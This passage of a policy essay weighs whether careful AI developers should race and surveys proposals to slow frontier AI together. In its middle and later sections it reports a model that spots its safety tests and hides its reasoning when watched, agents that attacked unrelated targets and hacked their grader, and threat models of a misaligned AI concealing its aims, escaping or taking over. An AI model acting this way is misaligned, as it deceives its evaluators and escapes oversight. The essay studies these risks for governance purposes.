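Nearly everyone who joins the race believes they would be more careful than the people already in it, though at most one developer can be the most careful. Musk and Altman believed this about Google. In 2017, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, two of OpenAI's founders, told Musk that they shared his fear of an "AGI dictatorship" under DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, but that the structure Musk wanted for OpenAI could make Musk himself a dictator. Musk later started a rival company, xAI.

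Some developers are more careful than others. They do more testing, for example, which outsiders can partly check. But a developer's belief that it is careful is poor evidence that it is, particularly when the belief justifies something it wants to do anyway.

Technical care also prevents only some of the possible disasters. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five:

- a misaligned AI takes over
- someone uses an aligned AI to seize power
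- a country starts a war to stop a rival from getting AGI
- a series of AI-driven disruptions makes society collapse
- people gradually hand over control to AIs that each do what they are told

Solving alignment would directly prevent only takeover by a misaligned AI. Fear of losing the race could still start a war, however carefully the leading developer tests its models.

Katzke and Futerman apply the same reasoning to the claim that an American victory would protect democracy. An AI strong enough to overpower other countries would also give the few people who controlled it overwhelming power within the United States. They might use it well, but the country would depend on their goodwill. If the project had been secret and rushed, voters and Congress would have had little chance to limit that power beforehand.

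### Can the leader spend its lead?

Even a lead longer than the safety work takes is useful only if the leader can keep it until the work is done. Katzke and Futerman doubt that a country could. They argue that a nuclear-armed rival would tolerate an American superintelligence project only if it didn't understand the stakes, didn't know how far the project had got, or thought it could win the race itself. If the rival didn't understand the stakes, the United States would have no reason to race. Hiding such a large project would be very difficult. And if the rival thought it could win, the race would be too close for the leader to have time to spare for safety work.

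Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner's plan needs several other things to go right. China would have to refrain from attacking before the United States reaches superintelligence, and then either accept American safety rules or lose a conflict without doing more damage than the United States could bear. The American government would also have to want to use its lead for safety, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign of this in the Trump administration.

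Theft could end a lead without a war. On a commonly used security scale, only a company at level 5 could withstand a determined attempt at theft by a powerful state. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put most AI companies at level 2 or 3. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic used to include level 4 security among the measures it would take as its models became more capable, but now only recommends it for the whole industry.

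Racing to get a lead also leaves less time for safety research. A developer that doubles its speed replaces each generation of AI in half the time, so its researchers have half as long to learn how to make that generation safe. Much safety research also consists of tests for dangerous behaviour, which are of little use if competition keeps the developer from stopping when its next model fails them.

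Supporters of racing can reply that some safety research requires the newest models, so slowing down delays that research. This is a good reason to have access to those models, but not necessarily to hurry to build the next ones. If the next model arrives six months later, safety researchers have to wait longer to study it, but they have six more months to find problems in the current one.

### Does joining speed up the others?

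Anthropic recognised in 2023 that research motivated by safety might accelerate the deployment of dangerous technology, so it published little of its work on making models more capable. A reader who replied to the forum post *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* found the company's reasoning coherent but disagreed with it, mainly about how much the company would accelerate the race and how bad that would be.

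A developer that joins the race can speed up its rivals even if it publishes nothing. It gives them one more competitor to worry about, and its products show them what is possible, just as Hiroshima showed the Soviet Union that an atomic bomb would work. If the rivals are already moving as fast as their chips and staff allow, one more competitor can't make their research much faster, but they may still respond by spending less time on safety.

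### A six-month lead and nine months of safety work

Suppose a careless rival will finish its AI in month 36. A careful firm that enters the race could finish an unsafe AI in month 30, 6 months ahead of the rival, but the safety work would take another 9 months. If the firm does all of that work, it finishes in month 39, 3 months after the rival. It could instead do just under 6 months of the safety work and finish slightly before the rival.

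Suppose that an AI built with no safety work has a 90% chance of causing a catastrophe, that each month of safety work lowers this chance by 10 percentage points, and that whichever AI comes first determines the outcome. If the rival ignores the new firm, the firm can do 6 months of safety work, and the risk is 30%. If the rival responds by finishing 2 months earlier, the firm has time for only 4 months, and the risk is 50%.

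Whether the firm has helped also depends on what the rival would have done alone. Without a competitor, the rival might have done some safety work during its 36 months. The table compares the risk if the firm enters with the risk if the rival had been alone.

| Rival speeds up by | Risk if the firm enters | Rival alone would do no safety work (90% risk) | Rival alone would do 3 months (60% risk) | Rival alone would do 6 months (30% risk) |
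|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 30% | 60 points lower | 30 points lower | no change |
| 2 months | 50% | 40 points lower | 10 points lower | 20 points higher |
| 4 months | 70% | 20 points lower | 10 points higher | 40 points higher |
| 6 months | 90% | no change | 30 points higher | 60 points higher |

The firm's entry lowers the risk if the months by which the rival speeds up, plus the months of safety work the rival would have done alone, total less than the firm's 6-month lead. If they total more, entry raises the risk. Entry therefore helps most against a reckless rival that is already going as fast as it can, and does the most harm against one that would have been fairly careful without competition.

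Even when entry helps, the careful firm may cause the catastrophe itself. In the best case in the table, it knowingly releases an AI with a 30% chance of disaster because the alternative is worse. If it refuses and completes all 9 months of safety work, the rival finishes first. The careful firm's entry then can't lower the risk, and raises it if the rival has cut safety work to stay ahead.

The first premise matters here too. Suppose governments would have had a 50% chance of stopping the reckless rival if it were alone, but have no chance of stopping two competing firms. The risk without the new firm is then 45% instead of 90%, so entry raises the risk if the rival speeds up by more than a month and a half.

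If Anthropic's case for working at the frontier is right, the example would change in the firm's favour. Suppose the firm's research shortens the safety work from 9 months to 6 without reducing the protection. If the rival doesn't react, the firm can finish all the safety work in time, and the risk is zero. If the rival speeds up by 2 months, the firm can do two thirds of the work, and the risk is 30% instead of 50%.

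The benefit is greater still if the firm publishes its safety methods and the rival adopts them, because the firm then lowers the risk even if it loses. Rendall and colleagues argue that countries have the same reason to share alignment methods, since none of them wants a rival to lose control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. But a firm could develop and share safety methods without trying to finish first, if it had access to good enough models.

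### The record since 2015

The companies that entered the race for safety reasons have reached the front. According to Second Thoughts, OpenAI and Anthropic now set the pace for the whole industry. This answers the old worry that careful people could never compete, but it also means that Anthropic now helps set a pace it once hoped not to quicken.

Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude is the clearest case of a company using a lead for safety, and one of the earliest. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. By March 2023, Anthropic had begun to deploy Claude, explaining that the gap between it and the best public systems had become smaller. Anthropic gave up a chance to be first, but its delay kept such chatbots from the public only until OpenAI released ChatGPT. It's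 also unclear how large the lead was, because other laboratories may have had equally good unreleased models.

OpenAI's record is mixed. In 2023 it promised 20% of the compute it had secured to a team working on aligning superintelligence. It disbanded the team in 2024, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a press report that it never kept the promise. But in 2026 it paused training and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. These measures were a real sacrifice, but they lasted weeks, and a developer might need much longer to make a superintelligence safe.

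Anthropic made the most explicit promise to stop. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, committed it to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safety measures in place before its models became more dangerous. Williams and Freund describe how the exceptions grew. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version allowed this if a competitor was about to reach the same level of danger without equivalent protection. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause. It now promises to keep its existing protections but will adopt some stronger ones only if other developers do or if it has a clear lead.

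Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, gives the reasoning in more detail. If one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Alexander had used almost the same reasoning in 2015 to argue against publishing AI research. Anthropic added that it was not yet in the position of that careful developer, which means it withdrew its promise in anticipation of having to choose between pausing and falling behind.

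Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to think it was better than keeping a promise that Anthropic probably wouldn't have honoured. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had become dangerous, because admitting it might have forced a pause. Even so, a careful developer that can promise to stop only once it has a clear lead is in a weak position to use the third premise, because in a close race it may never have that lead.

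Anthropic's policy did influence other developers. Eleven more companies adopted similar frameworks, which became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Competitors might have been less likely to follow the example of an organisation outside the race. Williams and Freund worry that companies that copied Anthropic's promises could now also copy its retreat from them.

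### What would have happened otherwise

To place OpenAI in the table above, we would need to know how much it sped up Google and how much safety work Google would have done without it. Google opened its chatbot, Bard, to the public within four months of ChatGPT's release, which suggests that OpenAI sped up Google's product releases, though not necessarily its research. Without OpenAI, Google might have stayed far ahead and used the extra time for safety, as Hassabis's worries about open-sourcing suggest, or it might have faced another competitor that cared less about safety than OpenAI did.

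Developers who cared about safety and joined the race increased the number of competitors, reached the frontier and found it difficult to keep promises that their rivals hadn't made. The record doesn't show whether their joining has made the world safer or more dangerous. No AI has caused a global catastrophe, but that is little evidence either way, since nobody has yet built the superintelligence that the argument is about.

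Internal documents could help us estimate how much a competitor sped up a company, if they showed that the company had brought forward training runs or cut safety tests after the competitor's announcement. The lawsuit between Musk and OpenAI made many of OpenAI's early emails public, but they contain much more about why its founders joined the race than about how Google responded.

Someone deciding whether to start a company today faces a different choice from Altman's in 2015. With several well-funded developers already competing, one more would probably speed them up less than OpenAI sped up Google, but would also find it harder to get a lead. A careful company already in the race can't simply undo its effect by leaving, because its staff could join competitors and its investors could fund them. Slowing down alone would achieve much less than slowing down together, as in Gan's model.

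## Agreements to slow down together

A developer that slows down alone may lose its place to someone less careful. If every competitor slows down by the same amount, nobody loses their place. Such an agreement is hard to keep, because any competitor that secretly skipped the safety work would pull ahead.

### What an agreement has to do

An agreement has to bind everyone who could finish during the delay. Suppose the leading companies agree to spend an extra 12 months on safety. A careless outsider eight months behind finishes four months before they do, but one 18 months behind finishes six months after them. A longer slowdown therefore has to include more developers, unless the outsiders mainly copy the leaders and so slow down with them.

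The agreement also has to limit speed. If it only requires safety audits, developers can pass the audits and hurry everything else, which is why Gan expected audits without a speed limit to leave the race as fast as before. Auditors may also be unable to judge safety. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra recognised about half of its safety tests as tests, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers told it that someone was reading. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Measuring how much compute a company uses for research is also hard, but chips don't behave differently when they are being audited.

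An agreement to slow down only works if rivals can detect cheating while they can still catch up. Researchers also have to make progress on safety during the extra time, because otherwise the agreement only delays the same dangerous AI.

### Amodei's three steps

In January 2026 Dario Amodei called even a substantial slowdown untenable, but on 12 September he asked for one. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for the change. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. Second, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had acted as a group, attacking targets unrelated to their task and trying to hack the system that graded them. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network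 of hijacked computers.

Amodei thought the pause some people proposed in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. Today's models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can study how that happens and how to prevent it. He believes an extra year or two of this work could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps:

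1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators permanent access like that of its own employees. They check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished models. Anthropic committed to this by itself.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Governments would have to help, because some forms of coordination between competitors raise legal problems.
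3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, paying close attention to whether anyone can verify it.

The first step makes cheating easier to see but doesn't slow anyone down. The limits come only with the second step, and Amodei did not say that Anthropic would adopt limits by itself. He also insisted that China must not overtake the United States and its allies. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants to keep restricting China's access to chips and to stop its developers from distilling American models, which means training a model on another model's answers.

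Many of the people who would have to slow down already wanted something done. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* dates an open letter on pacing to late July, and Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self improvement* says 1,300 people from American frontier companies signed it. Signing a letter is easy, but these people were asking for limits on their own employers.

### The replies

Sam Altman agreed that the industry had to pace frontier AI development and said OpenAI would also let in independent evaluators. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Demis Hassabis expressed support too. Elon Musk replied only "Dario is right", which Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes does not commit him to any particular policy.

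Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk later added that research itself was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. This much weaker agreement would protect the public from some misuse, but the companies would still race to build the next model, and they could use the unreleased ones to do it faster. An unreleased model could also escape.

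Neither government was interested. Alberto quotes Donald Trump's answer that "whoever wins AI wins", and an article in the Chinese newspaper Global Times that called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly. The Chinese objection has some basis in the essay, which makes China staying behind a condition of the slowdown and so gives it little reason to join.

### What the companies signed

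On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the one-page text. Each company promises four layers of control:

- monitoring of its models during training and deployment, including for unintended hacking
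- an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works
- an independent auditor or evaluator from outside
- a committee of independent board members that receives all the reports

The signers also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards and accepted that it might make sense to turn the steps into law later.

The accord included the best-known American developers, but no Chinese ones. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The text sets no limit on speed. It could make some cheating visible, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor or single method of testing. Each company can choose its own, so a rival would find it hard to compare the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding",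 but it creates no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino (2026) explains in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the "constitution" only "a start". But David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, as if the matter were settled.

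### Proposals for a real limit

By mid-November the idea of pacing was popular, but Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complained that nobody knew what it meant or how to enforce it. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers agree on limits they won't cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a specific milestone, according to the Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. The limits would use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and other measurements. Altman endorsed the idea. Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be or when it should begin.

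An agreement would have to rely heavily on the other measurements, because a limit on perplexity alone would barely have distinguished GPT-4o from the far more capable o3.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asks for a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing with audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits that would stop AI from completely taking over its own development, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. He says Anthropic has begun to work with embedded evaluators and has taken some first steps towards the rest.

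Such a law would need many Republican votes to override a veto. Wiblin writes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in November's elections. An override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so up to 40 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators would have to join every Democrat. Wiblin thinks this would be hard at today's level of concern, although 67% of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly and only 2% say it is too slow. He expects more from narrower measures, such as protection for whistleblowers and stronger security against theft.

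### Limiting the compute for research

The most detailed proposal for slowing companies within one country, *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026), starts by having companies regularly report how much compute they use for AI research, safety research and customers, and having outside auditors check the reports. Lifland argues that nearly every limit on AI research depends on this, even limits that don't mention compute. For example, if a rule made companies wait three months before using a new model internally, a company could break it on machines that nobody was monitoring, so the auditors would have to know what all the machines were doing.

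Once the reports exist, Dean and Larsen would have companies move compute away from capability research. They give this example.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Systems that screen for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The small remainder is customer use that the company also trains on. The plan is attractive in practice because the company keeps its chips and can earn money from them. Compute for customers rises by a factor of 2.7, and so does compute for safety and other research that doesn't advance capabilities. The extra research compute helps the company use the time gained by slowing down.

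Dean and Larsen estimate that capping capability research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay the point at which AI rapidly improves itself by about a year. A rough calculation using Gan's assumptions, including that compute doubles every six months, gives a similar answer. Cutting the share from 66% to 15% roughly halves the speed of progress at first, but the company's growing stock of chips soon makes up for the cut. Progress that would have taken 24 months takes about 34. The delay never exceeds 13 months, however long the race, because growth replaces the lost compute in that time.

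A fixed share therefore only delays the danger. Dean and Larsen accept this. They say a year is most likely too short to prevent AIs from taking over, and they want governments to use it to set up something more durable.

Auditors would also have to decide what counts as capability research. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both better behaved and more useful, as InstructGPT showed, so a company could report much of its capability research as safety research. Auditors would therefore need to understand the company's experiments as well as check its electricity use.

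### Plan A

The more durable arrangement that Dean and Larsen's group has in mind is an agreement between the United States and China. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published it as *AI 2040: Plan A*, a year-by-year story of what its members think governments should do. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) calls a joint regulatory regime with China its linchpin. (Scott Alexander wrote a little of the plan.)

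In the story, the American government realises in the late 2020s that it can't control AI as long as the race continues. It makes a deal with China, and other countries with large AI programmes or important chip factories join later. Each government regulates its own companies but can check what the others are doing. The companies publish how they train their models and what happens on their research machines, while customers' conversations stay private. A joint body decides which of the published methods are too dangerous to use.

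AI then improves steadily every year. In the mid-2030s, the countries pause development once AI is better than the top human experts, and large numbers of these AIs help with alignment research. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. If nobody has solved alignment by then, the countries can extend the pause.

Daniel Kokotajlo says in the interview with Rodriguez and Cox that he wants so much time because a clever, misaligned AI might hide its intentions until it no longer had to. Developers therefore can't simply release a system, see what goes wrong and fix it. They may also have to stop and restart training several times between now and superintelligence. He doubts that a decade would be enough for human researchers alone, but thinks that a very large number of fast, trustworthy AIs might finish the work in a few years. So the plan relies on making human-level AI trustworthy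 first.

Verification would be cheap by the industry's standards. The group estimates that the first set of monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and that later equipment would add 0.1–1% to the price of each new data centre, or $50 million to $500 million for a $50 billion data centre.

The political part is harder. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares the plan to a fairy tale in which leaders suddenly put aside politics and greed. The plan's creators put the chance of something like it happening at 5–20%, and Kokotajlo cites a chance of about 15% that it would still end in total catastrophe. He calls this playing Russian roulette with everyone, but considers every alternative worse. Together, the two estimates imply a chance of about 4–17% that the plan happens and avoids catastrophe.

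He has two answers to people who think rivals could never cooperate so closely. First, nuclear weapons hardly ever threaten the country that owns them, but he thinks an AI built under current conditions is more likely than not to turn on its makers, so each side has a selfish reason to hold back. Second, the United States and the Soviet Union coordinated constantly during the Second World War even though they didn't trust each other and Soviet agents were spying on the Manhattan Project. But both governments could see their common enemy, and it is much easier to doubt the threat from an unreleased AI that might be misaligned.

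### Does China have to agree first?

In Plan A's story, the international deal comes before serious domestic regulation. The AI Futures Project has since suggested that the United States could start alone and invite China to match it, partly because slower American companies would give Chinese companies less to copy.

How much less is uncertain, but ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow. They follow by distilling American models, adopting methods that someone else has already tested, buying the same training materials and sometimes stealing secrets. The article compares them to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind the leader. If American developers slow down, Chinese developers won't automatically keep their old speed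 and overtake them.

The article concludes that limits on compute or research methods would use up part of the American lead, but probably not all of it. Delaying only the release of models would probably preserve the lead and might even lengthen it, though capabilities would keep growing inside the companies.

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the United States can also slow down somewhat without falling behind China, because it has about nine times as much AI compute. If American companies cut capability research from 66% of their compute to 15% and China kept its share at 66%, the American companies combined would still have about twice as much research compute as China. But they don't work together, and if four companies had equal shares while China pooled all its chips, each company would have only half as much research compute as the Chinese project.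 Parrack considers this objection and the possibility that export controls fail.

A short American slowdown therefore looks possible without China's cooperation, but one much longer than the American lead would probably require it. The case for slowing down without China is also weaker if Chinese agents can steal the weights of unreleased models, because China could then keep up with those models as well as released ones.

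### Chips that can't train

Plan A leaves the world with more and more chips that somebody could use to race. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired pause" to avoid this. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* interviews two of them, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday. Under the proposal, factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips that run existing models efficiently but lack some of the operations needed for training. The new chips might also run only approved models. Governments would phase out the old chips as the new ones came into use.

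People could keep using AI during the pause, which might last ten years. Governments could enforce the pause at a few points in the supply chain. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, by members of the group, notes that only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, and that shipping each machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* also describes the supply chain as a significant source of leverage, although its author is fairly pessimistic about restraint overall.

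A quicker method would be to slow the cables between racks of chips. Chips in different racks must exchange huge amounts of data during training, but very little when a model answers questions in text. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* suggests replacing links that carry about 400 gigabytes a second with ones that carry 100 megabytes a second, which is 4,000 times less. Reinforcement learning might partly escape both methods, because much of its compute goes into having a model attempt tasks, which these chips and cables would still allow.

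### The threat of sabotage

An agreement also needs some penalty for breaking it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states already face one, even without a treaty. If a state came close to building a superintelligence, its rivals would have good reason to stop it, because they could expect either to be at its mercy or to share in the disaster if it lost control. They could begin by spying, then have hackers or insiders secretly sabotage the training runs, then openly attack the power supply or the data centres, and bomb them as a last resort. A state that expects this has less reason to try to build a superintelligence. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. It recommends building data centres away from cities and making clear in advance which actions would provoke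 which response.

States that rely on sabotage don't need to trust their rivals, but they need good information about them, and therefore much the same monitoring as states that sign a treaty. Suppose a state would lose 100 if its rival got superintelligence first and 20 if it started a war to prevent this. It attacks if it thinks the chance that the rival is about to succeed is above 20%. If the rival's project is years from success but so secret that the state puts the chance at 25%, it starts an unnecessary war. Inspections that reduced its estimate to 5% would prevent this.

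AI also advances gradually, so it isn't obvious at what point rivals should attack a project. Damaging a data centre delays a project but doesn't make anyone use the extra time for safety. The threat of attack seems more useful as a punishment for leaving an agreement than as a substitute for one.

### Secret projects and better algorithms

Anyone who breaks an agreement will try to do it secretly, which looks difficult for now. The group behind the hardwired pause estimates that training a model well beyond GPT-6 Astra would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and the cheater would have to convince the world that they were doing something else. The AI Futures Project similarly argues that a secret project with smuggled chips couldn't keep up with projects that operate openly.

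Cheating gets easier as time passes. If the world's compute doubled every year, then after seven years 1% of it would be more than the whole world has today. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* adds that methods would accumulate too, since companies under Plan A publish their discoveries even when the joint body forbids using them. A cheat could apply all the forbidden methods at once and might have superintelligence within a week. The number of companies and countries able to do this would rise throughout the 2030s. Plan A proposes destroying new data centres if the deal collapses, but that would not stop a cheat who finishes before anyone notices.

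Plan A is thus vulnerable to Alexander's original objection. Publishing research makes it easier to check and keeps the official competitors level, but it also gives a careless outsider everything except the hardware. The plan is safe only if compute monitoring is very good. A hardwired pause reduces the supply of dangerous chips, so a cheat would have fewer to use.

Limits on chips don't stop people from finding better algorithms, which let a training run use fewer chips. Suppose a dangerous run takes 300,000 chips today, and inspectors can't reliably find a group of 500. The estimates described earlier include rates of 1.9 and six for how many times more efficient training becomes each year. At the lower rate, the run will fit on 500 chips after about ten years, and at the higher rate, after about three and a half. A pause that relies on chip limits might last only that long. A pause would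 probably slow algorithmic progress too, but nobody knows by how much.

### Who would gain from a slowdown

Some critics think the leading companies want a slowdown because they are ahead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei published his essay.

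A cap on research could protect the leaders. Suppose a leader has 100 units of compute and puts 66 into capability research, while a newcomer has 10 units and puts in 9 because it has few customers to serve. If capability research is capped at 15% of each company's compute, the leader can use 15 units and the newcomer 1.5. The leader's advantage grows from about 7 to 1 to 10 to 1, because the newcomer can no longer make up for its size by concentrating on research. Exempting small companies would solve this, but it would also exempt Dr. Amoral if Dr. Amoral ran a small company.

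The leading companies have an interest in a slowdown, which is a good reason for governments to set the limits and choose the auditors instead of leaving this to the companies. That interest doesn't show that the danger is invented. Plan A goes further by letting other companies and countries catch up, which the current leaders have much less reason to want.

Mowshowitz has nearly the opposite complaint in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei says that Anthropic improves the whole industry by setting an example, and that this works best from the front, though he admits that being in front also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate, so he thinks the example isn't worth the extra speed, particularly as Amodei concedes that a company in second place can also set an example.

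### What people would lose by waiting

Slowing AI development delays its benefits, even if everyone slows down together. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and AI might make many such cures available sooner. The Institute for Progress would therefore slow AI research only if companies automate it beyond a threshold agreed beforehand. The companies would then have to move resources into spreading the benefits of existing AI or reducing the risks. This avoids slowing down unnecessarily, but the threshold has to be early enough to leave time to act, and AI may be advancing very quickly by the time companies reach it.

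The loss would also be smaller than it sounds, because most proposals let people keep using existing models, which businesses have barely begun to use. In Plan A's scenario, economic output roughly doubles every year during the slowdown, and by 2036 or 2037 only 8% of Americans still have jobs.

Suppose a one-year delay would cause 6 million deaths, about a tenth of the world's annual deaths. Human extinction would kill more than 8 billion people. Counting only people alive today, the delay prevents more deaths than it causes if it lowers the chance of extinction by at least 0.075 percentage points. For someone who thinks the chance is 10%, the delay would need to remove less than a hundredth of that risk. Someone who thinks it is one in 10,000 should refuse the delay, because even eliminating the risk would not make up for the deaths. Anyone who expects developers to waste the year should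 also refuse, however worried they are about extinction.
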